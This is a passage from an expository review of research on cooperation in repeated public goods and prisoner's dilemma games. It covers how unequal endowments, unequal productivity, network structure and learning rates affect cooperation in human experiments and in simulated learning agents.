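While cooperation lasts, agent i earns eᵢ + Yᵢ − Cᵢ per round. If it withholds its contribution, it saves Cᵢ at once but earns only eᵢ in every later round, a loss of Yᵢ − Cᵢ each time. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so withholding does not pay if

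Cᵢ ≤ (Yᵢ − Cᵢ) × δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δYᵢ ≥ Cᵢ.

Full cooperation can last only if this holds for every agent with a positive endowment. The strategy behind it, known as Grim, carries the harshest possible threat, because an agent can always keep its own endowment. Hauser and colleagues proved that if Grim cannot sustain full contributions, no other strategy can. Even when the condition holds, nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, so cooperation may never start.

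### Splitting 100 units between two agents

The table compares δY with C for each of two agents with multipliers of 1.8 and 1.2, a total endowment of 100 and δ = 0.4.

| Endowments (more productive agent first) | More productive agent | Less productive agent | Can full cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 12 against 5 | 18 against 20 | No |
| 60 and 40 | 9.6 against 6 | 21.6 against 16 | Yes |
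| 90 and 10 | 2.4 against 9 | 32.4 against 4 | No |

With equal endowments, the less productive agent defects because it gets back only 0.6 of each unit it contributes, while the other gets back 0.9. Moving ten units to the more productive agent leaves the less productive one with less to withhold and more to lose if the other stops contributing. At a 90 to 10 split, the poorer agent contributes so little that the richer one would lose little without it. Cooperation can last if the more productive agent holds between 52.6% and 70.6% of the total.

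The poorer agent also gains from this inequality. If endowments are split 60 to 40 and both agents contribute everything, each receives 78, compared with the 50 each keeps when endowments are equal and neither cooperates.

Unequal endowments have no such advantage when everyone is equally productive. If everyone's multiplier is r and the total endowment is E, the condition becomes

δ ≥ [(n − r)/r] × eᵢ/(E − eᵢ).

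The right-hand side is largest for the richest agent, and any departure from equality makes the richest agent richer. For two agents with r = 1.5, the lowest sufficient δ rises quickly:

| Endowments | Lowest δ at which full cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.33 |
| 60 and 40 | 0.50 |
| 70 and 30 | 0.78 |
| 75 and 25, or more unequal | None |

This result depends on returns being proportional to contributions. Hauser and colleagues also considered three equally productive agents in a game where the two largest contributions count extra. With their parameters, δ had to be at least 0.4 when endowments were equal, but 0.2 was enough when two agents each held half the total endowment and the third held nothing.

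### How much inequality is best?

An unequal split can make cooperation both easier to sustain and more productive. In *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024) showed that these two benefits are generally greatest at different levels of inequality. In the example above, a split of about 62 to 38 sustains cooperation down to the lowest possible δ, 0.27. At δ = 0.4, the most productive split that still sustains cooperation is about 71 to 29. It raises the total payoff from 157 to 162, but it no longer sustains cooperation if δ falls below 0.4.

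When the most productive distribution of wealth differs from the one that makes cooperation easiest to sustain, the most productive one is provably more unequal. In simulations of two agents with multipliers of 1.9 and 1.3, total payoffs peaked somewhere between the two distributions. With more noise, the best split was usually closer to the one that makes cooperation easiest to sustain.

The case for inequality weakens in large groups. An agent with multiplier rᵢ gets back rᵢ/n of each unit it contributes. When n is large, this return is close to zero for everyone, so differences in productivity hardly affect who is most tempted to defect. A bound derived by Hübner and colleagues implies that, in a group of 100 whose highest multiplier is 2.7, the richest member is less than 2% richer than the poorest under the distribution most favourable to lasting cooperation.

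In small groups, the best distribution can give one member no endowment. Hauser and colleagues give an example with multipliers of 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1, a total endowment of 1 and δ = 0.5. With equal endowments and full cooperation, each agent earns 0.61. If the most productive agent instead receives 0.8 and the second 0.2, each earns 0.87, including the third, who has no endowment. But the third agent gets nothing if the other two stop contributing.

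In *Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games*, Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues (2025) found that agents can produce more benefit per unit contributed by varying their contributions over time than by keeping them constant, for example when one agent is more productive than all the others. Varying contributions raised the highest achievable total payoff only if agents could save part of their endowment for later rounds.

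### An experiment with five kinds of pairs

Under Grim, a single mistake ends cooperation permanently, so it is a poor model of how people behave. Hauser and colleagues therefore also simulated agents who occasionally make errors and try new strategies. These agents used introspection instead of copying one another, so the limit of one half does not apply to these simulations.

Cooperation in these simulations usually relied on a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. An agent using it contributes everything if all agents gave the same share of their endowments in the previous round, and otherwise contributes nothing. After one defection, everyone withholds for a round and then contributes again. A defector therefore gains C, then loses the benefit of mutual cooperation, Y − C, for only one round. The strategy is stable if δ(Y − C) ≥ C, which is harder to satisfy than the condition for Grim.

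Hauser and colleagues tested their predictions on 436 people recruited online, who played in fixed pairs. Each pair received 100 tokens per round, and both players knew each other's endowment and multiplier. They played at least 20 rounds, and after that each round had a one-half chance of being followed by another. The last two columns below show C and Y − C for the player with the stronger temptation to defect. This is the richer player or, if endowments are equal, the less productive one.

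| Treatment | Endowments | Multipliers | Net cost of contributing | Gain from mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 10 | 30 |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 15 | 5 |
| Unequal productivity | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 3.75 | 12.5 |
| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | 26.25 | −2.5 |

Win-stay, lose-shift can be stable only in treatments where the last column exceeds the one before it. It therefore cannot be stable when only endowments are unequal or when inequality is misaligned. In the misaligned treatment, the richer player would earn 72.5 under full cooperation but 75 if no one cooperated, so no threat could keep that player contributing everything.

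Contributions were much lower in those two treatments. The results cover the first 20 rounds played by the 203 pairs who finished. Surplus is the pair's gain over its endowments, as a percentage of those endowments.

| Treatment | Pairs | Share of endowments contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 42 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments | 42 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivity | 40 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
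| Aligned inequality | 39 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Misaligned inequality | 40 | 45.5% | 23.1% |

In the misaligned treatment, the richer player contributed 39.7% of their endowment and the poorer player 62.9%. In about one round in eight, both gave 25 tokens, which was all of the poorer player's endowment and a third of the richer player's. In the aligned treatment, both players contributed about 73%.

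Aligned inequality increased payoffs but not cooperation. People gave almost the same share of their endowments as when only productivity differed, and the surplus rose because more of the tokens belonged to the more productive player. The less productive player started with half as much as with equal endowments but earned nearly the same, 70.8 tokens per round compared with 72.2.

The experiment did not test the prediction that equal endowments can prevent cooperation. With multipliers of 1.9 and 1.3, equal endowments allow full cooperation at any δ above about 0.37, and the players knew they would meet at least 20 times. Testing the prediction would require much shorter interactions.

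### When the group must reach a threshold

In the linear game of Hauser and colleagues, every additional contribution increases what the group receives. In a threshold game, the group succeeds only if total contributions reach a certain level, as with preventing a climate tipping point. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, compared the two games in 16 treatments with almost 1,700 students. In pairs, 550 students played the linear game and 554 the threshold game, in the same five treatments as before. In groups of four, 312 played the linear game and 276 the threshold game, with full equality, aligned inequality or misaligned inequality.

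Each pair received 48 units per round, split either 24 to 24 or 36 to 12. In the linear game, the two players' multipliers averaged 1.6. In the threshold game, each player received 20 if the pair produced at least half of what full contributions would have produced, and nothing otherwise. Everyone played one session in each role, with a different partner each session, and the analysis covers 20 rounds per session.

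| Compared with full equality | Linear game, pairs | Threshold game, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal endowments | Lower contributions | Fewer successes, lower surplus |
| Unequal productivity | Similar contributions | Similar success |
| Aligned inequality | Similar contributions, highest surplus of all | Fewer successes, lower surplus |
| Misaligned inequality | Lowest contributions and surplus | Fewer successes, lower surplus |

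In the linear game, pairs contributed around 70% of their endowments in the three most cooperative treatments and about 55% with misaligned inequality. Both players gave everything in 43.5% of rounds with aligned inequality, but only 18.3% with misaligned inequality. These results, from students in a laboratory, closely match those Hauser and colleagues found with people recruited online.

Players in the threshold game face a different problem. Suppose they have 36 and 12 units and are equally productive, so that they need to contribute 24 units between them. They can do this in several ways:

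| Contributions (richer player first) | Richer player's payoff | Poorer player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of endowment: 18 and 6 | 38 | 26 |
| Same amount: 12 and 12 | 44 | 20 |
| Each follows the rule that costs it less: 12 and 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Nothing | 36 | 12 |

The first two outcomes are both equilibria, and both players prefer either one to giving nothing. But if each player follows the rule that lets them contribute less, their total is too small and they lose what they contributed. When endowments are equal, both rules require 12 units from each player. Pairs with unequal endowments failed most often in the early rounds, before they had settled on a division.

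Wang, Hilbe and Zhang attribute the contrast to different motives. In the linear game, players gave more after their partner had given more, and they seemed to care about contributing equal shares of their endowments. In the threshold game, players' contributions were weakly or negatively related to their partner's previous contribution, since one player's generosity lets the other give less. Players in this game seemed to care about both equal shares and equal amounts, which can conflict.

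A learning model weakly supports this interpretation. Its simulated players responded to their partner's last contribution and disliked unequal amounts and unequal shares, with the strength of each dislike adjustable. The best fit for the linear game gave no weight to equal amounts, whereas the threshold game required some weight on both equal amounts and equal shares. But the researchers adjusted three parameters per game to match five average surpluses, so a close match is not surprising. A single set of parameters for both games fitted less well and predicted too much success in threshold games with unequal endowments.

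The threshold game's design also removes most of the benefit of giving resources to the more productive player. Doing so increases what the pair can earn in the linear game, but in the threshold game it raises the threshold without raising the reward. If both players give half their endowments, their total payoff is 64 in every treatment. Pairs with aligned inequality could still save a little if the more productive player contributed more than half, and in some pairs only that player contributed. Aligned inequality might do better under a fixed threshold, which a more productive group could reach with smaller contributions.

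The main contrast also appeared in groups of four. In the linear game, contributions were similar in all three treatments, but groups with aligned inequality again had the highest surplus. In the threshold game, both kinds of inequality reduced success throughout the session, so unequal groups did not learn to coordinate as the pairs had.

Three of the five threshold treatments for pairs reuse data from *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* (Wang, Couto and colleagues, 2023). In that study of 558 people, about 90% of attempts succeeded when endowments were equal, even if one player was two or three times as productive as the other. Pairs succeeded less often when one player had two or three times the other's endowment. When asked afterwards what was fair, participants most often chose equal shares. Yet when pairs with unequal endowments failed, it was usually because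 the richer player or both players gave less than half.

### Earlier experiments with unequal endowments

Many earlier experiments found that unequal endowments lower contributions. In most of those that Hauser and colleagues review, people differed in endowment but not in productivity. The richer people therefore could not also be the more productive ones, so the theory gives no reason to expect inequality to help cooperation in these experiments.

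In an experiment by Hargreaves Heap, Ramalingam and Stoddard, groups of three either had equal endowments or contained one person each with 20, 50 and 80 tokens. People with 20 or 50 tokens behaved much the same in both kinds of group, but those with 80 gave less in mixed groups. This fits the condition for equal productivity, which depends on one agent's endowment divided by the combined endowment of the others. For someone with 80 tokens, this ratio is 80/160 in an equal group and 80/70 in a mixed one, so sustaining that person's contributions requires a δ about 2.3 times as high in the mixed group. The comparison is only rough, because most of these experiments had a fixed number of rounds that participants knew in advance.

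Cherry, Kroll and Shogren found that unequal endowments lowered contributions whether people had earned their endowments in a quiz or received them at random. When Buckley and Croson gave half of each group 25 tokens and the other half 50, both halves contributed about the same amount, so the richer players gave a smaller share of their tokens.

Before 2019, few experiments combined two kinds of inequality. Chan and colleagues found that inequality could increase contributions when the people with more resources also benefited more from the public good. However, their game was not a strict social dilemma, because contributing nothing was not an equilibrium. Van Gerwen and colleagues raised the productivity of either the more or the less skilled members of a team, describing the increase as training, and found no difference in total contributions. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the game,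 which had six rounds and a known end, may have been too short for reciprocity to develop, and that presenting the training as a gift from an employer may have encouraged its recipients to contribute.

One experiment found a benefit from economic differences without this kind of matching. Van Klingeren (2020), in *Playing nice in the sandbox*, had 344 people in Britain and the Netherlands share a common resource, where cooperating means limiting one's own use. Economic differences increased cooperation when they were the only differences, but reduced it when participants also differed socially and culturally. The theory for public goods does not directly cover this game.

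### Visible wealth

Inequality may also affect cooperation through what people know about one another's wealth. In *Inequality and Visibility of Wealth in Experimental Social Networks*, Nishi, Shirado and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned starting wealth to 1,462 people and had them play a game with their neighbours in a network. Starting wealth had a Gini coefficient of 0, 0.2 or 0.4, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and a value near 1 means one person owns nearly everything. Some participants could see their neighbours' wealth and others could not.

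High initial inequality did little harm by itself. When participants could see each other's wealth, they cooperated less, had fewer connections and ended up with less total wealth. Groups that started out unequal also ended up more unequal when wealth was visible. Richer and poorer participants reacted differently to seeing each other's wealth. These findings make it harder to blame inequality alone for the low contributions in other experiments, where participants often knew one another's endowments.

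But visible inequality does not always reduce cooperation. Hauser and colleagues told both players each other's endowments in every treatment, and pairs with aligned inequality contributed as much as equal pairs. Participants may react differently to a rich partner whose contributions are especially valuable to them, though neither experiment tested this directly.

### Resources spread unevenly in space

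Unequal resources can also affect cooperation in structured populations, where agents interact mainly with those nearby. *Resource heterogeneity can facilitate cooperation* (Kun and Dieckmann, 2013) simulates such a population and gives some agents more resources than others. When the temptation to defect was so strong that agents with equal resources would all have defected, unequal resources allowed cooperation to emerge. When the temptation was much weaker, inequality could reduce cooperation. The level of inequality that is best for cooperation therefore depends on how strong the temptation to defect is, even when agents are equally productive.

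*Resource heterogeneity and the evolution of public goods cooperation* (Stilwell, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar benefit in bacteria. Some *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cells release siderophores, molecules that collect iron for both the cell that releases them and its neighbours. Populations divided among rich and poor patches maintained more of this cooperation than populations with the same average resources spread evenly.

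The researchers attribute this to cooperators doing best in patches with plentiful resources and large populations. Suppose cooperators leave 20% more offspring than average in a rich patch and 10% fewer in a poor one. If both patches hold 500 cells, their average advantage is 5%. If the rich patch holds 900 cells and the poor one 100, it is 17%, because most cells live where cooperators do well.

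## Experiments with people on networks

Testing whether uneven degrees affect people's cooperation takes a larger experiment than testing unequal endowments, because hubs are rare and each one needs many neighbours. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) compared cooperation on a lattice and on an uneven network. They ran the experiment in December 2011 with 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 in the Spanish region of Aragón, and found no difference in cooperation between the two networks.

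### A lattice and an uneven network

The researchers placed 625 of the students on a 25-by-25 lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, and the other 604 on a network where people had between two and 16 neighbours, with an average of 3.13. The degree distribution implies that more than half of the people on the second network had only two neighbours, and that about 17 had ten or more.

In each round, everyone chose to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all their neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 points each. A defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. Dividing these payoffs by 7 gives the game used in many of the simulations (R = 1, P = S = 0), with T at about 1.43. Participants kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds, then played 59 control rounds in which everyone's neighbours changed each round.

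On both networks, cooperation began at around 60%, fell quickly to about 40%, and then drifted down to about 30%. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016), which later modelled the experiment, puts the final level at about 35%. In the control rounds, cooperation was low from the start. But the same people played these rounds after watching cooperation decline for 51 rounds, so the control does not cleanly separate the effect of fixed neighbours from that of experience.

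Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no significant relation between a person's number of neighbours and how often that person cooperated, whereas hubs in the simulations did cooperate. However, their experiment had so few hubs that they could easily have missed a real relation.

Participants could not see a hub's total earnings. Their screens listed each neighbour's choice and earnings, but the software divided those earnings by the neighbour's degree and multiplied them by the viewer's own. Suppose a participant defects against two cooperating neighbours and earns 20. One neighbour is a hub with 16 neighbours, 15 of whom cooperate, so the hub earns 105. The participant's screen shows 13.1 for the hub, so defection looks like the better choice.

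Participants in effect saw averaged payoffs. When Szolnoki and colleagues simulated games with averaged payoffs, cooperators practically died out above T = 1.2 on both kinds of network. Agents who copy one another could therefore also have produced low cooperation on both networks at T = 1.43, so the similar decline on the two networks does not by itself show that people don't copy.

### Moody conditional cooperation

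The stronger evidence against copying comes from individual choices. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues checked whether people switched when neighbours who had made the other choice earned more per game than they did. People's own last move and the share of their neighbours who had just cooperated predicted what they did next, but the largest such difference in earnings did not.

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, had already found this pattern, known as moody conditional cooperation, in an experiment in Madrid. A person who follows the rule does the following in each round:

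1. Note the share ρ of neighbours who cooperated in the last round.
2. After cooperating, cooperate again with a probability that rises with ρ.
3. After defecting, cooperate with a lower probability, which stays about the same or falls as ρ rises.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues estimated these probabilities of cooperating:

| Last move | Lattice | Uneven network |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.46 + 0.12ρ | 0.48 + 0.13ρ |
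| Defected | 0.35 − 0.15ρ | 0.31 − 0.03ρ |

On the lattice, people who had cooperated did so again 46% of the time if no neighbour had cooperated and 58% of the time if all four had. For people who had defected, the probability of cooperating fell from 35% if no neighbour had cooperated to 20% if all four had.

To check whether people responded to their neighbours, the researchers moved each person's sequence of choices to a random position in the network, and repeated this a million times. After the moves, people's choices were no longer related to their neighbours' choices. People who had just cooperated still differed from those who had just defected, because each person's sequence stayed intact.

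That difference may partly reflect lasting differences between people rather than moods. Suppose half of a population cooperates at random in 20% of rounds and the other half in 60%. Across the population, people will then cooperate 50% of the time after cooperating in the previous round and 33% of the time after defecting. These figures are close to the estimates, although nobody in this example reacts to their own last move. In the experiment, individual rates of cooperation ranged from almost zero to almost 100%.

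### Why the network stops mattering

The result confirmed a prediction in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues, 2012), which simulated 10,000 agents using estimates from the Madrid experiment. Some agents mostly cooperated, some mostly defected, and the rest followed the moody rule. Average cooperation was the same in a well-mixed population as on a lattice, a random network or a Barabási–Albert network. The network strongly affected only how earnings were spread among agents.

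A hub has no special influence in this model because agents ignore one another's earnings. Degree does not affect how an agent responds to its neighbours either, because the agent responds to the share of them who cooperate. Suppose 40% of the population cooperates. A leaf with two neighbours sees no cooperators 36% of the time, one 48% of the time and two 16% of the time. A hub with 16 neighbours usually sees a share near 40%. The average share is 40% for both, and because an agent's response is linear in that share, both respond the same way on average. This calculation treats neighbours' choices as independent, which is only approximately true, but the simulation results closely match it.

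If c is the share of people who cooperate in one round, the lattice estimates give the share in the next round as

c × (0.457 + 0.122c) + (1 − c) × (0.350 − 0.149c)

The calculation does not include the number of neighbours. Starting from 60%, calculated cooperation falls to 42%, then 38%, and settles at 37%. With the estimates for the uneven network, it falls to 45%, then 40%, and settles at 39%. Both results match the rapid initial drop in the experiment but not the slow decline to 30% that followed, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute to conditional cooperators giving up and becoming defectors.

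The model can't predict what would happen with different payoffs. Its probabilities come from people playing one particular game, and it doesn't describe how those probabilities would change if cooperation became more valuable.

### Three lattices compared

Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner’s Dilemma experiments*, looked for the same behaviour in three experiments, which they named after the cities of the groups that ran them. The Plön data come from *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, and the Zaragoza data from the lattice in the 2012 experiment.

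| | Plön | Madrid | Zaragoza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 4 by 4 | 13 by 13 | 25 by 25 |
| Neighbours | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Participants | 240, in 15 groups | 169 | 625 |
| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 10, 7, 0, 0 | 10, 7, 0, 0 |

Cooperation started between 55% and 70% and ended between 15% and 35%. It fell fastest and furthest in Plön, where a cooperator gave up a point for each defecting neighbour. The moody pattern appeared in all three experiments.

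Grujić and colleagues found no significant evidence of imitation, though they could not strictly rule it out. People's choices matched the last choice of the highest earner in their neighbourhood between 63% and 76% of the time, but with only two options, many matches occur by chance. When the researchers moved people's sequences of choices to random positions, they found a similar number of matches.

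This comparison supports the account of how people make decisions, but it adds no evidence about uneven networks because, within each experiment, every participant had the same number of neighbours.

### Learning from one's own earnings

People could produce the moody pattern without paying attention to their neighbours' choices. In reinforcement learning, a person tends to repeat a choice that earned at least as much as they hoped for, and otherwise tends to switch. Suppose someone with four neighbours in the Zaragoza experiment hopes for 14 points per round:

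| Cooperating neighbours | Earnings from cooperating | Earnings from defecting | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | Switch in either case |
| 3 | 21 | 30 | Repeat in either case |

When more neighbours cooperate, a cooperator becomes more likely to cooperate again and a defector becomes less likely to start cooperating.

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, simulated agents who followed the moody rule and adjusted its probabilities in one of seven ways. When agents copied one another, the outcome generally depended on the network, and often everyone ended up defecting. When they chose the best reply to their neighbours, everyone always defected. Only reinforcement learning produced stable probabilities similar to those estimated from people. Cooperation then settled at around 30% on every network, provided that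 agents aimed for a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

*Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) reached a similar conclusion with another learning model. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) then tested the idea on people playing in groups of four. Learning models with no information about the other players' choices fitted the data about as well as the moody rule. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues point out that this result is inconclusive, because people can infer from their own earnings how many others cooperated. Their own model combines learning with a desire to follow social norms. It reproduces both the decline in cooperation and the differences between individuals, but it assumes that the network has no effect.

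These explanations differ on what people notice and want, but in all of them people ignore how much their neighbours earn. A hub with high earnings therefore influences each neighbour no more than a leaf with low earnings does.

### Were the payoffs high enough?

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, proposed that most earlier experiments had failed because cooperation was not valuable enough. By the rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues, b/c must exceed the number of neighbours, k. The ratio was 3 in Plön, where people had four neighbours. For games that do not have a single b and c, Rand and colleagues used a generalised ratio,

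(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S)

which was 17/3, or about 5.7, in Madrid, where people had eight neighbours.

They tested the rule on people arranged in rings. In the first experiment, 109 people played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when the researchers reshuffled positions every round. In the second, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds, with b/c and k each set to 2, 4 or 6. After an initial adjustment, cooperation was stable when b/c exceeded k and kept falling when it did not. Cooperators also formed clusters only when b/c exceeded k.

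*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) argues for an alternative explanation, that local interaction supports cooperation through direct reciprocity. Rand and colleagues note that people also met the same neighbours repeatedly in the earlier experiments and in their own treatments with low b/c, yet cooperation declined. Repetition alone is therefore not enough to sustain cooperation, but reciprocity could still sustain it when b/c is high.

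In a later experiment, reported in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020), 144 people played on 4-by-4 lattices with four neighbours each and b/c = 5. Cooperation fell from 50% to between 30% and 40%, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. This result does not contradict the rule, because b/c > k is an approximation for large populations. For 16 agents with four neighbours each, the exact formula of Allen and colleagues gives a critical ratio of 7, so a ratio of 5 was too low. The treatments in which Rand and colleagues found stable cooperation meet the exact condition at their average group sizes.

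The Zaragoza experiment is a more serious problem for the rule because its ratio of 5.7 exceeded the critical ratio on both networks, which is about 4.0 for the lattice and, by the approximation of Fotouhi and colleagues, about 3.2 for the uneven network. Rand and colleagues note that the researchers tested each network only once, and that teenagers may experiment more than older participants.

Frequent experimentation can break up clusters of cooperators. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010) had suggested this as the reason that neighbours had no visible effect in Plön. When b/c exceeded k in the study by Rand and colleagues, participants defected only 5.1% of the time if they and all their neighbours had just cooperated. At that rate, in theory, cooperation needs a b/c ratio of about 5 among people with four neighbours. The estimates from the Zaragoza lattice imply that people in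 the same position defected 42% of the time, so the ratio needed there may have been far above 5.7. But people may also defect more because they see little prospect of cooperation, in which case the failure of cooperation is partly a cause of the frequent switching.

Everyone in a ring had the same number of neighbours in Rand and colleagues' experiments, so the experiments do not test uneven networks. They do show that a fixed network can help people cooperate, which makes it harder to claim that networks never matter to people. They also suggest how the number of neighbours, k, might matter. When the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds k, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour at least breaks even, and people may keep cooperating as long as they do not lose by it. At b/c = 6, someone with four neighbours needs one of them to cooperate, but a hub with 16 needs three.

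Research on group size also suggests that hubs may cooperate less. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied the number of players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma while holding the main payoffs constant. Cooperation fell as groups grew, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do. A hub that must make one choice for all its neighbours faces similar uncertainty. However, everyone in these groups had the same number of partners, so the experiment does not measure the effect of unequal degrees.

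### Do people copy higher earners?

Grujić and Lenaerts also tested imitation directly. They showed 80 of their participants the neighbours' choices and earnings, and showed the other 64 only the choices. Both groups followed the moody pattern and cooperated at similar rates overall. But people who could see earnings responded more strongly when neighbours earned more. In the fitted model, someone whose earnings matched a neighbour's switched about 29% of the time in either group. If the neighbour was 10 points ahead, the rate rose to 44% for people who could see earnings and 35% for those who could not.

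The moody pattern is therefore compatible with some imitation, and people do not always ignore what others earn. Grujić and Lenaerts caution that participants may have been reacting emotionally to unequal earnings instead of deliberately copying a successful neighbour.

The experiments are evidence that imitation does not fully describe how people play these games. They do not refute the mathematical results, which assume that agents copy in a specified way. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to people and suggest that networks may still affect cooperation among microbes, whose payoffs affect how much they reproduce.

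None of these experiments has tested whether people would copy a hub because of its wealth. The Zaragoza participants could not see a hub's total earnings, and the participants in Grujić and Lenaerts's experiment all had four neighbours, so there were no hubs to copy. A direct test would put every group on the same uneven network, then show some groups their neighbours' total earnings and other groups their neighbours' earnings per game.

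## Artificial agents that learn at different speeds or want different things

Hubs sustain cooperation in the early simulations because their neighbours copy them. Agents that learn from their own rewards don't copy anyone, and they cooperated about equally on every network in Cimini and Sánchez's simulations. But learners can also differ in how fast they adjust their strategies, or in how much weight their designers have them give others' rewards. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that different learning speeds alone can turn a population of defectors into one of cooperators.

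### Adjusting a strategy to one's own payoff

In the model, every agent repeatedly plays the donation game with every other agent. Each has a reactive strategy, which responds only to the partner's previous move and consists of two probabilities. Reciprocity, p, is the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and forgiveness, q, is the probability of cooperating after the partner defected.

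| Strategy | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 − c/b |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 |

The simulations keep both probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, so agents occasionally make errors. After each set of games, every agent works out which small change in p and q would raise its own average payoff fastest and moves its strategy in that direction. The agent's learning rate determines how far it moves. This method, called gradient ascent, resembles introspection more than imitation because the agent ignores what others earn.

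Whether an agent gains by cooperating more depends on how strongly its partner responds. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p = 0.9 after the agent cooperates and q = 0.2 after it defects. If the agent cooperates in ten more rounds out of every hundred, it loses 10c, but the partner cooperates in about seven more rounds, which gives the agent 7b. In general, cooperating more benefits the agent only if p − q exceeds c/b.

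When b is twice c, the gap between p and q must therefore be more than 0.5. Only one in eight randomly chosen strategies has such a large gap, so most agents in a pair learn to cooperate less. Lowering p narrows the gap, while lowering q widens it. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that agents who share a strategy with too small a gap, and learn at the same moderate rate, can never widen it enough to make cooperation worthwhile. When they simulated 1,000 isolated pairs with random starting strategies and slight noise in learning, nearly 99% of the pairs ended up cooperating less than 5% of the time.

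### What slow learners preserve

The main simulations had 2,500 agents with random starting strategies and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, still averaging 0.2, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, which earns everyone almost as much as unconditional cooperation would.

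The difference arises early, when every agent gains by lowering both p and q, and the fast learners soon become defectors. But p matters only after a partner has cooperated, so once most agents defect, an agent gains almost nothing by lowering p and mainly lowers q. Slow learners that began with a high p still have most of it by then, and they keep it while their forgiveness (q) disappears.

Both populations reach a state in which nobody forgives. By then, the population with varied learning rates has more defectors and a lower average p, but its most reciprocal agents have a higher p than any in the uniform population. These few agents matter because when two of them meet, a single accidental act of cooperation leads them to reciprocate many times. By Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, if an agent has p = 0.9, one partner like itself gives it an incentive to raise p that is about 42 times as strong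 as the incentive to lower p that one defector gives it. If the agent and its partner both had p = 0.6, the defector would have the stronger effect. Reciprocal agents therefore become more reciprocal, then more forgiving, and eventually the defectors follow.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates once forgiveness had disappeared. The population that had learned at varied rates until then still became cooperative when all its agents switched to the same low rate. The population that had learned at a uniform rate still ended in defection when its agents switched to varied rates.

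Varied update rates made little difference on regular networks in Meng and colleagues' model of copying, but varied learning rates matter in Wolfe and Plotkin's model, even though everyone plays everyone else.

The researchers also varied the benefit-to-cost ratio and the spread of learning rates in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, using 25 sets of starting strategies for each size. In the narrowest spread, every agent had a learning rate of 0.2. In the widest, half had a rate of 0.01 and half had 0.39, and an even spread of rates fell between the two. Cooperation became more common as the benefit-to-cost ratio rose, and a wider spread of rates allowed it at lower ratios. At some low ratios no spread led to cooperation, and at some intermediate ones only a wide spread did. With ten agents, the same settings often led to cooperation in some runs and defection in others, but with 1,000 the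 settings almost completely determined the outcome.

Varied learning rates also helped cooperation recover. In 500 tests, Wolfe and Plotkin moved some or all of 250 agents slightly away from generous tit-for-tat. Populations with varied rates always returned to full reciprocity, while those with uniform rates never did. By contrast, when agents imitate others based on payoffs and mutations are rare, populations choosing among three strategies (always defect, tit-for-tat and always cooperate) cycle indefinitely between cooperation and defection.

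Adding random noise to each agent's learning also led populations with uniform learning rates to something close to generous tit-for-tat. Slow learners can preserve reciprocity but not create it. They had some to preserve in these simulations because the initial strategies were spread over the whole range, including some close to tit-for-tat.

### Different degrees of concern for others

Wolfe and Plotkin's agents all pursue their own payoff. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) instead trained neural networks with different goals. Each agent had a target for how rewards should be divided between itself and the others, expressed as an angle. A target of 0° meant that the agent should receive everything, 45° that rewards should be divided equally, and 90° that the others should receive everything. Each agent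 learned to maximise its own reward minus a penalty for missing its target.

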